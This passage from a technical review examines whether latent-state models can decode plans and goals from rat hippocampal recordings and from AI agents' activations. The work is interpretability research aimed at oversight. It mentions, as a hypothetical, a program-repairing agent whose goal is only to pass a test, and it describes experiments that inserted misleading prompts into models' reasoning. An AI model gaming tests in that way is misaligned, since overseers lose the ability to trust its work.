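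But this pattern could also arise if rats tend to stop replaying after a success. Suppose every replay has a 30 per cent chance of reaching Home and a rat always stops once one does. In any series of three, the first two must have failed, while the third still has a 30 per cent chance of success. The replays would seem to improve even though each one's chance of success had stayed the same. The team could remove this bias in the agent by drawing a second, separate simulation each time and scoring that one. They couldn't do the same in rats, because nobody can measure how likely a rat currently is to choose each move. They think the bias is less likely in this task because the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway.

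The resemblance between the agent and the rats is weak evidence of planning at best. The agent's designers made its simulations look like forward replay, and the rat data come from recordings that Widloski and Foster had already used to argue for planning, so those data are not independent support.

### Can a decoded sequence reveal an intention?

Gillespie and colleagues came close to testing this directly by training a statistical model to predict whether a rat's next choice would be right or wrong from how many times it had replayed each important arm. The model did little better than chance. In the open arena, sequences matched the upcoming path on average, but that average doesn't show how often a single sequence would predict the rat's next move.

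Replay may also be the wrong signal to study for immediate plans. While a rat is moving, its place cells fire several times a second in brief sequences called theta sweeps, which usually start near the rat and run ahead of it. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied 137,651 of these sweeps in five rats. The rats had to reach a goal by stepping between platforms, with only two to choose from at each step, so they often could not head straight for the goal.

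The sweeps tended to point towards the goal even when the rat was moving another way, and did so more consistently before correct choices than before mistakes. But their direction did not predict which way the rat would move next, so they revealed something about where it was trying to go but not the steps it would take to get there. Sequences during ripples, when the rat was still, also tended to lead towards the goal.

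A decoded sequence can be good evidence of which places are important to an animal, and sometimes of where it is trying to go. It is much weaker evidence of what the animal will do next, and on its own it can't show that the animal uses the sequence to decide. A stronger test would be to change the content of particular replays and see whether the animal's choices change too. Cutting short every ripple, regardless of the route replayed, can't show whether the content affects those choices.

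## How do network activations differ from spike counts?

Researchers can stop an AI agent's network partway through a task, edit an activation and see whether the next action changes. But a hidden Markov model designed for spikes would decode activations badly, mainly because the probabilities it assigned to hidden states would be far too close to 0 or 1.

### Sparse counts and dense vectors

Spike counts are whole numbers, never negative and usually zero. The coordinates of a network activation can be positive or negative and are rarely exactly zero, so the emission model has to be something like a Gaussian instead of a Poisson distribution. Researchers can also record a network more completely. On the straight tracks, Maboudi and colleagues recorded between 41 and 203 neurons per session, a tiny sample of the hippocampus. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open language model, researchers can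 record all 4,096 coordinates of an activation at every layer.

The usual problem with spikes is too little evidence. In the three-place example, a single spike and the transition matrix carry similar weight (ten to one and eight to one), so each can correct the other. Activations provide thousands of numbers at every step, which together can easily outweigh the transition matrix.

A place cell's spikes are evidence for one part of the track, but a single coordinate of a network's activations usually has no such interpretation, because networks seem to represent concepts as directions that run across many coordinates. Researchers call these directions features. They think a network can hold more features than it has coordinates, as long as only a few are active at once, and they call this superposition.

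A network can represent three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, the activation's direction shows which one it is, but when all three are equally active, they cancel out and the activation looks as if none were. In general, each feature changes many coordinates together, so their values are correlated. An emission model that treats coordinates one at a time misses these correlations and models coordinates instead of features.

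### Where the randomness comes from

The emission model for spikes treats variation in a place cell's spike count between passes as noise. A network has no such noise because its weights and input determine its activations. The same text produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding differences.

A hidden Markov model of activations still has to allow for variation around each latent state's average. This variation comes from everything the latent state leaves out, such as the current word, the grammar and the topic. Averaging over repeats can remove neural noise but not this variation. The variation is also structured, since a topic, for example, may last for many sentences. If topics account for more of the variation than plans do, the fitted latent states will probably correspond to topics rather than plans.

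An agent's run has other sources of randomness. Software samples each token from the probabilities the network computes, and the environment can respond differently between runs, for instance when a website fails to load. One different token can change every activation after it.

Developers can switch off the random draw by always taking the most probable token, but a rerun may still differ because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If each step is rounded to three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101. Servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change that order. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how such differences spread through layers and later steps until they change a token. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), outputs also vary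 with the type and number of processors, although 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminates the problem. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that custom software can make repeated runs identical to the last bit.

An easier solution for decoding is to save the text of the run and pass it through the network again. The text can't diverge, so only tiny rounding differences remain.

### Layers, tokens, sentences or actions?

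Spikes happen in physical time, which researchers cut into bins. With a network, they have to decide what counts as one time step.

The hidden Markov model's time steps could follow a single token from layer to layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, enough for a short sequence, but each layer has its own weights, so a single transition matrix is unlikely to suit them all. A plan that covers many actions can't be carried out while the network processes one token, though the network could represent the plan during that time.

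A hidden Markov model could instead step from token to token at one layer. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) measured changes between tokens and between layers in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. Changes between tokens distinguished correct from incorrect solutions across many of the upper layers, while changes between layers did so only at a few depths. A record of one layer may therefore miss useful information.

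Many changes in activation from one token to the next reflect wording. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, found that changes from sentence to sentence were orders of magnitude larger, so they used the activation at the end of each sentence. They then discarded the smallest changes as jitter, which might also have removed moments when the network stayed in one latent state. Their roughly 9,800 reasoning traces contained about 40,000 transitions, or about four each, so the sequences were short even compared with replay.

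Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, also used the last token of each sentence, since it can carry information from all the tokens before it. Averaging over the whole sentence gave less distinct latent states and worse predictions. They argue for a middle layer because early layers have not yet formed the relevant representations and the last ones mostly help predict the next word. But several of the paper's own comparisons use the last layer, so the choice of layer is not settled.

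For an agent, the natural time step might be one action, since logs record exactly when each action happens and people tend to describe plans in terms of actions. But an agent may write ten tokens before one action and several thousand before the next, and a run of two hundred actions gives the hidden Markov model only two hundred observations. Harrasse and colleagues studied written reasoning and make no claim about tool use or agents.

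### Why attention strains the Markov assumption

When a transformer processes a token, its attention can draw on every earlier token. An instruction at the top of a long task can therefore affect a step thousands of tokens later, even if the activations in between show no sign of it. In a hidden Markov model, the past can affect later steps only through the current latent state. We could restore the Markov property by treating the entire text so far as the state, but long texts almost never repeat, so we couldn't estimate the transition probabilities.

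Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance of the next activation. By chance, 500 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would account for about 12 per cent of the variance of another random vector, so neighbouring activations seem to share far more than a label for the current step. A hidden Markov model that leaves out this dependence will count much of the same evidence again at every token.

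The activations also varied in more directions as the text went on. A hidden Markov model uses the same emission model throughout, so it may end up with some latent states for the start of a text and others for the end.

Harrasse and colleagues tested the Markov assumption on their decoded latent states. In a Markov chain, squaring the transition matrix gives the probability of moving from one state to another in two steps. The decoded states matched this prediction more closely for reasoning models than for scrambled sequences, and letting each state depend on more than the previous one usually didn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. But the decoder assumes a Markov chain, so its output will tend to look like one.

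### How the model becomes too certain

Suppose a model has two latent states, and the average value of each coordinate differs between them by 0.1 standard deviations. A single coordinate then tells us almost nothing. If all 4,096 coordinates are independent, though, their evidence adds up on average to

4,096 × 0.1² / 2 = 20.5 nats

at every step. (A nat measures evidence on a logarithmic scale, and n nats multiply the odds by eⁿ.) This amounts to odds of nearly 800 million to one. A transition matrix that prefers one state to another by 98 to 1 contributes only 4.6 nats, so the activations settle the matter by themselves. That would be fine if the coordinates really were independent, because the two states would then be easy to tell apart.

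Now suppose the coordinates are copies of 40 independent ones, each repeated about 102 times. The true evidence is 40 × 0.1² / 2, or 0.2 nats, which is odds of 1.2 to 1, so the transition matrix should determine the decoded state at almost every step. But a model that assumes independence still computes 20.5 nats on average, because it treats every copy as separate evidence.

It also multiplies chance variation by 102. With Gaussian coordinates, the apparent evidence would favour the wrong state in about 38 per cent of steps, and in 35 per cent of steps it would be strong enough to override the 98-to-1 preference. The model's posteriors are then overconfident, and because its transition probabilities no longer matter, it decodes much like a memoryless decoder. Real activations are not simple copies of one another, so the error would be smaller, but a posterior of 0.999 from such a model should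 not be trusted without checking the correlations.

The model could avoid the error by estimating how every pair of coordinates varies together. But a full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656 separate numbers, and each latent state may need its own matrix. The table compares the sizes of emission models with 30 latent states, counting the numbers needed for the averages.

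| Emission model | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| Poisson rates for 100 neurons | 3,000 |
| Gaussian, 4,096 coordinates treated as independent | about 246,000 |
| Gaussian, a full covariance matrix for each state | about 252 million |
| Gaussian, ten shared factors for each state | about 1.4 million |
| Gaussian, full covariance after projection to 40 dimensions | 25,800 |
| Autoregressive, after projection to 40 dimensions | 73,800 |

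The model also can't use a full covariance matrix until it has more than 4,096 observations from each latent state. A billion tokens of text would be plenty, but a few hundred actions would be far too few.

### Very large coordinates

Some coordinates of activation vectors are so large that they can distort any method based on distance or variance. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 24 versions of open models from eight families. In 20 of them, at least one coordinate was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size in the same vector. In Gemma3-27B-it, the largest was about 696,000 and the median was 31. In a sum of squares, that one coordinate contributes about as much as 500 million coordinates of median size.

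According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these extreme values occur at a single token position and hardly change with the input. They carry almost no information about what an agent is doing, but a fitted model could use a whole latent state to represent them. Leaving out the token that marks the start of the text helps, as does rescaling every coordinate to the same spread. Luo, Feng and colleagues did both in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026). Researchers should rescale only their copy of the activations, because removing the large values from the network itself can make it perform worse.

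Better design may not remove these large values. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate channel that should have made the large values unnecessary, but the values reappeared inside that channel. Their size does vary a lot between model families. In the Qwen3.5 models that Chen, Tian and colleagues tested, the peaks stayed below 1,000.

### The remedies and what they cost

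Projection keeps only the directions in which activations vary most, usually found with principal component analysis (PCA). In the copying example, 40 directions would capture all 40 sources, but Carson and Reisizadeh's 40 directions kept about half of the variance. A plan might be in the other half, since a direction can matter for behaviour even if activations vary little along it.

A low-rank covariance keeps every coordinate and describes the correlations with a few shared factors. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) used ten factors per region to divide the activations of two models into up to 32,000 regions, fitting each version to 100 million activations. The method works at scale, but ten factors may be too few. In the copying example, ten factors could account for ten of the 40 sources, and the remaining coordinates would still contribute about 15.4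 nats of mostly false evidence.

The regions also suggest what latent states might capture if each time step is one token. Some regions covered a single word, such as "in", across different contexts, and others covered broad themes such as films or emotions, but neither kind is a step in a plan.

Autoregressive emissions deal with the overlap between successive activations. The model predicts each activation from the one before, using a different rule for each latent state s:

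zₜ₊₁ = Aₛ zₜ + bₛ + noise

Content carried over from the previous activation then no longer counts as new evidence. The result is a switching model, which Carson and Reisizadeh, and also Harrasse and colleagues, use. But a latent state now represents a pattern of change, which is harder to interpret than a place or a step, and the rule uses only the previous activation. With all 4,096 coordinates, each matrix A would have 16.8 million entries, so researchers have to reduce the number of dimensions first.

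Researchers can also train a network to do the dimensionality reduction. Harrasse and colleagues used CEBRA, a method from neuroscience that trains a small network to put neighbouring steps close together and distant steps far apart. CEBRA gave longer-lasting latent states than PCA, which tended to break the reasoning into many short pieces.

But training the embedding to pull neighbouring steps together could itself create persistence. To test this, the team retrained it on random pairs of steps from the same trace. On one set of maths problems, the probability of staying in a latent state fell from 0.74 to 0.50 for the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-14B, and from 0.82 to 0.76 for the version trained to reason. The reasoning version was still more persistent, but much of the ordinary version's persistence seems to have come from the embedding.

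### Sparse autoencoder features as observations

Researchers can also convert activations into something more like spike counts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that expresses each activation as a weighted sum of features from a large dictionary. The weights are never negative, and nearly all are zero. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained several kinds, with about 20 of 16,384 features active at each token.

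The weights are not whole numbers, so a Poisson distribution still doesn't fit. An emission model could instead give each feature a probability of being active in each latent state and a separate distribution for its strength when active. With 30 latent states, the model would need 491,520 of these probabilities, plus the parameters of the strength distributions.

A bigger concern is that standard sparse autoencoders treat each token separately. Lubana and colleagues show that training them amounts to assuming that features at different tokens are independent. The autoencoders can also assign different features to nearly identical activations. A smooth path might then look like a series of jumps, and a hidden Markov model could infer changes of latent state that never happened.

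The information in the features does last, though. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik found that after a feature became active, later activations kept leaning in its direction. They did so for longer in ordinary documents than in documents made of unrelated sentences. The team then built an autoencoder that learns how long each feature should last:

hₜ = λ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) aₜ

Here a is the feature's strength at the current token, h is its running value, and λ is a number between 0 and 0.999 that the autoencoder learns for each feature. An old signal halves with every token if λ is 0.5, and about every 690 tokens if λ is 0.999. Most features decayed quickly and a few decayed slowly. The slowest indicated the subject of a text almost as well as features the researchers had selected using subject labels.

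This is encouraging, because a latent state is supposed to capture information that lasts. But the running values, h, are smooth by construction, so a hidden Markov model fitted to them could find long-lasting states even in random input. Fitting the model to the strengths at each token, a, would be safer.

The range of timescales is also a problem for an ordinary hidden Markov model, which has only one latent state at a time. For example, the subject of a text may stay the same while an agent goes through several steps of a plan. Separate chains of latent states could track the subject and the plan step, but three chains with ten states each have 1,000 possible combinations of states.

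The conversion loses information too. In Gemma-2-2B, the new autoencoder accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in the activations, about the same as the standard ones. Shafran and colleagues found that, on average, 75 per cent of the active features in the sparse autoencoders they studied could not be interpreted directly from the context. Every layer of every model also needs its own autoencoder, which *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) describes as prohibitively expensive.

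### What AI researchers gain

Researchers can record every activation in a network, so the data never have gaps caused by a missing electrode. At two bytes per number, saving every layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 262 kilobytes per token, or 16 gigabytes for a run of 60,000 tokens. Researchers can instead save only the text and recompute the activations.

Data are also plentiful. Luo, Feng and colleagues collected a billion activations, more than a million times the number of bins in an average track session of Maboudi and colleagues. Activations from neighbouring tokens overlap, so the set contains less information than a billion independent observations would. The activations also come from ordinary web text. Runs in which an agent pursues a known and unusual goal are much rarer, and researchers may have to create them.

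Researchers can rerun an agent in ways that are impossible with a rat. They can return it to the same step a hundred times, continue with different random draws, and see which later steps change. They can also change one sentence of its instructions and keep everything else the same. If a decoded latent state is supposed to represent the agent's goal, it should change when the goal changes and stay much the same when only the wording does.

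Editing an agent's activations could show whether a decoded sequence affects what the agent does. However, a large edit can push an activation outside its normal range and garble the text. Luo, Feng and colleagues trained a model to move edited activations back towards typical ones, and the text became more fluent for the same strength of effect. Without a precaution like this, an edit might change the agent's behaviour just by disrupting the network. Comparing the edit with equally large edits in random directions would help to rule that out.

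## What have models with switching latent states found inside language models?

Researchers who train a small network on the output of a hidden Markov model know the true latent states, because they built the model. They can therefore compute the correct posterior at every token, and they have found that the network's activations contain it. Other researchers have fitted switching models to the activations of ordinary language models writing out their reasoning. Those results are much harder to interpret because nobody knows the true latent states.

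### Networks trained on a known process

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. The source has three latent states, one for each place in the pattern. Someone who starts reading partway through can infer the current state with the forward pass, rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 after each digit. The paper calls the resulting posterior a belief state.

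| Digits read so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three posteriors give the same prediction for the next digit, but different predictions for the one after it. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose information it needs one step later.

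Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on another three-state process, whose possible posteriors form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They used linear regression to predict the posterior from the 64 numbers in the final activation. The predictions reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, every prediction fell at the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone could not have produced the fractal.

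A further test used two random digits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ. This process has 36 distinct posteriors, and many of them give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the posteriors (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The final layer had lost the distinctions between posteriors that give the same prediction, and the team recovered them only by combining all the layers.

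*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks contain the same arrangement of posteriors. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the result to text produced by several hidden Markov models at once. The transformer keeps a separate posterior for each, in nearly perpendicular directions. For three chains with ten states each, this takes 27 free numbers instead of the 999 needed for one joint posterior.

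These posteriors describe the source of the text. To find an agent's plan, we would want latent states of the network itself, and these experiments don't show that it has any. The regression also had to be trained on the correct posteriors, much as place-field decoding needs a camera to track the animal's position.

### A latent variable planted in ordinary text

English has no known transition matrix, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, generated text with a small, known one. Gemma-2-2B, a language model, wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a much smaller network on the text alone.

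An ideal observer who knows the ring and can run the original model under every direction identifies the active direction 76 per cent of the time. A linear probe on the small network's activations identified it 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The probe accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in the ideal observer's posterior.

Most of the explained variance doesn't depend on the ring. A control network was trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, and its activations still accounted for 41 per cent of the variance on the same documents. A network can reach that figure by recognising each direction from recent words. Knowledge of the transitions seems to add about 8 percentage points.

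Jerpelea also found an artefact that can mislead anyone looking for sequences in activations. The average activations for the eight directions formed a ring in the correct order. However, activations just after a switch still contain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour on the ring, so averaging them can produce a ring even if the network has learned nothing about the order.

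To avoid this, Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first switch in each document. The ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation, but a targeted search found a weaker ring that accounted for 38 per cent of the variance between the averages. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control networks, the true order did not fit unusually well.

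Evidence from text without a planted variable is limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model's features for groups that might represent a posterior. Only one group was supported by both prediction and interventions on the network, and the paper describes its findings as preliminary. It also cautions that features covering different parts of one topic can form the expected shape without representing probabilities.

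### Hidden Markov models learned from the prompt

Ordinary language models can also predict the output of a hidden Markov model they have never seen, using only the examples in the prompt. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 234 hidden Markov models with 2 to 64 latent states. With up to 2,048 observations in the prompt, the language models' predictions were often nearly as accurate as those of the Viterbi algorithm given the true parameters. In a representative comparison, the language model also predicted better than a hidden Markov model fitted with EM.

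Given more than 1,000 trials of a real mouse's behaviour, the language model correctly predicted the mouse's next choice 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 82.2 per cent for a hidden Markov model designed by neuroscientists. The language model did much worse than a specialised model on rats that were still learning which choice earned a reward.

A network can predict well without tracking latent states. When the latent state changes quickly, a predictor that knows the true parameters but sees only the latest observation does nearly as well as Viterbi. The language models also did best when the latent state changed quickly, and when the sequences were not very random. They learned more slowly when latent states had long-lasting effects, as the steps of a plan would. Dai and colleagues studied only predictions, and they call extracting the transition and emission probabilities from a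 network's internals "nontrivial".

### Four regimes in written reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh looked for latent states in eight open models, with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, as the models reasoned through questions from standard benchmarks (seven according to the abstract, eight in the text). They first used a single linear rule for all the reasoning traces to predict the activation at the end of each sentence from the activation at the end of the previous sentence. This gave an R² of 0.51.

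The errors fell into clusters, which suggested that more than one rule applied. Four clusters scored best on BIC and AIC, so the switching model has four regimes. It was fitted to the 40-dimensional projection and had an R² of about 0.68 on held-out traces.

Part of that improvement came from the projection. In a separate comparison, a single rule in the same 40 dimensions reached 0.58 and the four-regime model reached 0.74, so the regimes added about 0.16. The paper does not explain why the four-regime model scores 0.68 in one place and 0.74 in another. It interprets the regimes as phases such as breaking a problem down, putting an answer together or getting stuck in a loop, but does not systematically check this interpretation against the text.

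The fitted rules carried over better to new tasks than to new language models. A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B on maths problems had an R² of 0.73 on those problems, 0.65 when the same network answered general questions, and 0.48 when Mistral-7B solved the maths problems. Latent states learned from one agent may therefore be of little use for another.

In their most relevant experiment, the pair came closer to observing the hidden state directly. They inserted misleading prompts into the reasoning of two language models and, after each sentence, asked the model whether a piece of misinformation was true. A switching model with three regimes predicted whether the language model would end up accepting the claim, with an accuracy of 0.88 for Llama-2-70B and 0.85 for Gemma-7B. It beat the simpler methods, although the paper's text and table give different scores for them. Only some of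 the traces contained misleading prompts, so part of this accuracy could come from detecting the prompts.

### Reasoning models and their base models

Harrasse and colleagues studied how training a model to reason affects its latent states. They compared four base models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters with versions trained for reasoning, using three sets of maths problems and one set of general knowledge questions. Their switching model has the autoregressive form from the previous section, in which each regime has its own linear rule for predicting the next vector from the current one.

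Each vector z is a compressed version of the activation at the end of a sentence. The team fitted the model with EM and used BIC to choose the number of regimes.

The compression comes from CEBRA, the encoder that pulls neighbouring sentences together. For each sentence, training reduces

−log [exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ))]

where z⁺ is the vector for a neighbouring sentence, each z⁻ is the vector for a distant sentence or one from another problem, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is small when a sentence's vector is much more similar to its neighbour's than to the rest.

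The table shows the averages for each pair, with the base model first.

| Pair | Effective number of regimes | Probability of staying in a regime | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

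Despite the paper's title, *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, persistence barely changed in two of the four pairs, and in one of those it fell slightly. It also fell when Harrasse and colleagues tracked a Llama model through a short course of reasoning training. They therefore put most weight on the last column, which measures how far the transition probabilities are from being equal. That measure rose in every pair, which they interpret as a sign that the transitions had become more differentiated.

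But the last column adds almost no information to the other two. If a model has K regimes, stays in its current regime with probability p and has no other transition probability above 1/K, this distance is exactly p − 1/K. For the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, the formula gives 0.78 − 1/3, or 0.45, and the reported value is 0.43. All eight values in the column match the formula to within 0.02. The distance therefore provides very little information about which regime tends to follow which, and a sequence depends on that order.

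The team's comparison across datasets has a similar weakness, because transition matrices with different switching patterns can still score high. The matrices from three of the four datasets had similarity scores of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. But with four regimes and a 0.8 chance of staying in the same regime at each step, a matrix for regimes that follow a fixed cycle and one for regimes that switch at random would score 0.88.

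The number of regimes increases clearly for two pairs and only slightly for the others. Some of the increase might come from longer traces, since reasoning models usually write more and BIC tends to allow more regimes when there are more data.

The test of the Markov assumption from the previous section gives more information about order, although the decoder biases the result towards looking Markov. Sequences from reasoning models did better on the test than scrambled sequences, while results for base models were more scattered.

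### How much of the order comes from the method?

Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each trace and refitted the switching model. For the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B on one set of maths problems, the average stay in a regime fell from 8.0 sentences to 3.0. The regimes had improved predictions of the next vector over a single linear rule when the sentences were in their original order, but made them worse in every setting after shuffling.

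So the regimes depend on the order of the sentences. But the team shuffled the sentences without retraining the encoder, which had learned to group sentences that were adjacent in the original text. This test therefore can't separate order in the activations from order that the encoder added.

The retraining on random pairs, described in the previous section, better tests whether pulling neighbours together causes the persistence. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the probability of staying in the same state fell from 0.66 to 0.58 for base models and from 0.81 to 0.79 for reasoning models. Pulling neighbours together therefore seems to explain only a small part of the persistence, although its effect was large in some settings. The reasoning model was still more persistent than the base model in all 12 combinations, though in one the values were 0.66 and 0.65.

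The random pairs still came from the same problem, so this encoder may have learned to recognise problems. A regime that represents a type of problem would last through much of a trace without corresponding to a step in the reasoning. Ordinary PCA has neither bias, and it also showed a difference between base and reasoning models, although its regimes were shorter.

Another possible explanation for the difference in persistence follows from a theorem in the paper. If a model has more regimes than it needs, it can split one regime into copies without changing the likelihood. For example, if a regime with a 0.8 chance of continuing at each step is split into two copies that are equally likely at each step, the chance of staying in the same copy is only 0.4.

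The team used five regimes for every model, both in the test with random pairs and in a comparison limited to problems that both versions solved. In the second comparison, persistence rose from 0.71 to 0.90 for Qwen2.5-14B. However, BIC had chosen only about three regimes for the base model, so the extra two could have artificially lowered its persistence. When BIC chose the number of regimes for each version, the two versions were almost equally persistent.

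In all six comparisons on two sets of maths problems, the regimes improved prediction more for the base model than for the reasoning model. This also fits poorly with the idea that reasoning training makes the regimes more important. The gains in R² were modest, from 0.04 to 0.12, and may be overstated because the method uses the whole trace, including later sentences, to assign each sentence to a regime.

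### Does the network use the regimes?

Harrasse and colleagues describe two experiments as causal. In the first, they swapped the labels of the regimes so that the fitted model applied the wrong rule at each step. Its predictions became much worse, which shows that the rules differ. But the team changed only their statistical model, so the result can't show whether the network uses the regimes.

In the second experiment, the team did change the activations of a base model as it wrote its answer. Every 20 tokens, they found which regime of the matching reasoning model was nearest to the base model's activations, looked up the most probable next regime, and pushed the activations in the direction that the switching model associated with that next regime. They tried this on problems that the base model had failed eight times out of eight. With the pushes, it solved between 22 and 60 per cent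 of them at least once in eight new attempts.

The baseline of zero is misleading because the team chose problems that the base model had failed to solve. Suppose the base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It has a 66 per cent chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 34 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight more attempts without any intervention. A fair comparison needs new attempts without pushes and others with equally large pushes in random directions, but the paper reports neither.

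Even if the effect is real, it may not come from the order of the regimes. The probability of staying in the same regime is about 0.8, so the most probable next regime is usually the current one. Most of the pushes therefore probably steered the base model toward continuing what it was doing.

The regimes may still be useful for dropping unpromising answers early. Harrasse and colleagues estimated which regimes were associated with wrong answers. Their method starts four answers, pauses each a quarter of the way through, and continues only the one with the best score, which combines time spent in those regimes with several other measures. It then generates some additional answers and chooses among them.

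Pruning was more accurate than self-consistency in 11 of 12 settings, and by 4.5 percentage points on average across all 12. Self-consistency samples several complete answers and picks the most common one. The largest gain was 12.5 points, but self-consistency's score in that setting had a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so the size of that gain is very uncertain.

A signal can predict errors without having discrete regimes or being part of how the network reasons. Furuya and Tanimura reduced the movement of activations to a single continuous score, which tended to be higher for correct answers in five reasoning models. The number of tokens in the answer was also a competitive predictor. In the one case they checked, the score still predicted correctness among answers of similar length.

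### Stages of work or goals?

To find out what the regimes stood for, Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence with a stage of reasoning. In the smallest of the three models they examined, one regime contained 78 per cent of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68 per cent of those that checked earlier work. Statements of the final answer were also concentrated in one regime in all three models.

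The regimes therefore seem to represent kinds of work. They were least specific for the stages closest to planning, because sentences that set up the problem or proposed a plan were spread across several regimes. Even a regime that isolated the sentences proposing a plan would identify only that stage of the trace, not what the plan was.

Every trace in the experiment had the same goal, which was to answer the question, so the experiment could not have found goals. The program-repairing agent from the first section could go through the same stages whether its goal was to produce a working program or only to pass the test, and a switching model like this one could assign the same regimes in both cases.

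### Starting from choices instead of activations

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, first fitting latent variables to behaviour and then looking for matching changes in activations. This order leaves less freedom to invent an interpretation afterwards.

The game has four buttons. One shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to name the unusual one. An ideal player tracks the posterior probability that each button is the unusual one. A single red from button A raises A's probability from 25 to 37.5 per cent, while a green lowers it to about 6 per cent. The game is like a hidden Markov model whose latent state, the identity of the unusual button, never changes during play.

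The team's behavioural model allows for imperfect players. One parameter describes whether a player weights early or recent evidence more, and others describe habits and how firmly the player acts on the evidence. The behavioural model predicted held-out choices better than a player's overall button frequencies did, for humans and every language model tested.

They then recorded the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open model that can reason at low or high effort. In one example game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. The behavioural model implied that the network would follow the evidence at high effort and keep choosing C at low effort. For each button, the team averaged the activations from the rounds in which the network chose it. At high effort, the activations moved away from the average for C at round 12 and settled near the average for A from round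 14. At low effort, they stayed near the average for C.

The match is encouraging, but it comes from one game, and Guiomar and colleagues call it correlational. Because choices define the averages, activations would move from C to A whenever the network's choices did, even if nothing inside the network corresponded to the fitted memory. A stronger test would use rounds in which the behavioural model's memory had changed but the choice had not. The variable is also a belief about a button rather than a goal, which the instructions had already set.

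## Have plans and goals been decoded from AI agents by other methods?

Researchers have decoded plans from AI agents, most convincingly from a small network that plays a puzzle game. They predicted its future moves from its activations, and when they changed those activations, it took a different route. The evidence from language models is weaker. Probes, which are small models trained to predict some property from activations, can often predict a future word or the next few actions, but the language model doesn't always use the information the probe relies on. The goals researchers have recovered are mostly ones they had put into the prompt or trained into the model themselves.

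### A plan in a box-pushing network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error. Jensen and colleagues designed their maze agent to simulate routes, but this network had no such ability built in.

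The team guessed that the network might store its plans square by square. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were the four directions and "never". The correct answers came from what the agent did in the rest of the game.

Each probe's only input was the 32 activations that one layer of the network holds for that square. With 160 parameters, it was far too small to solve the puzzle on its own. The probes still did much better than similar ones given the board instead of the activations, so the network must have done most of the computation needed for the predictions.

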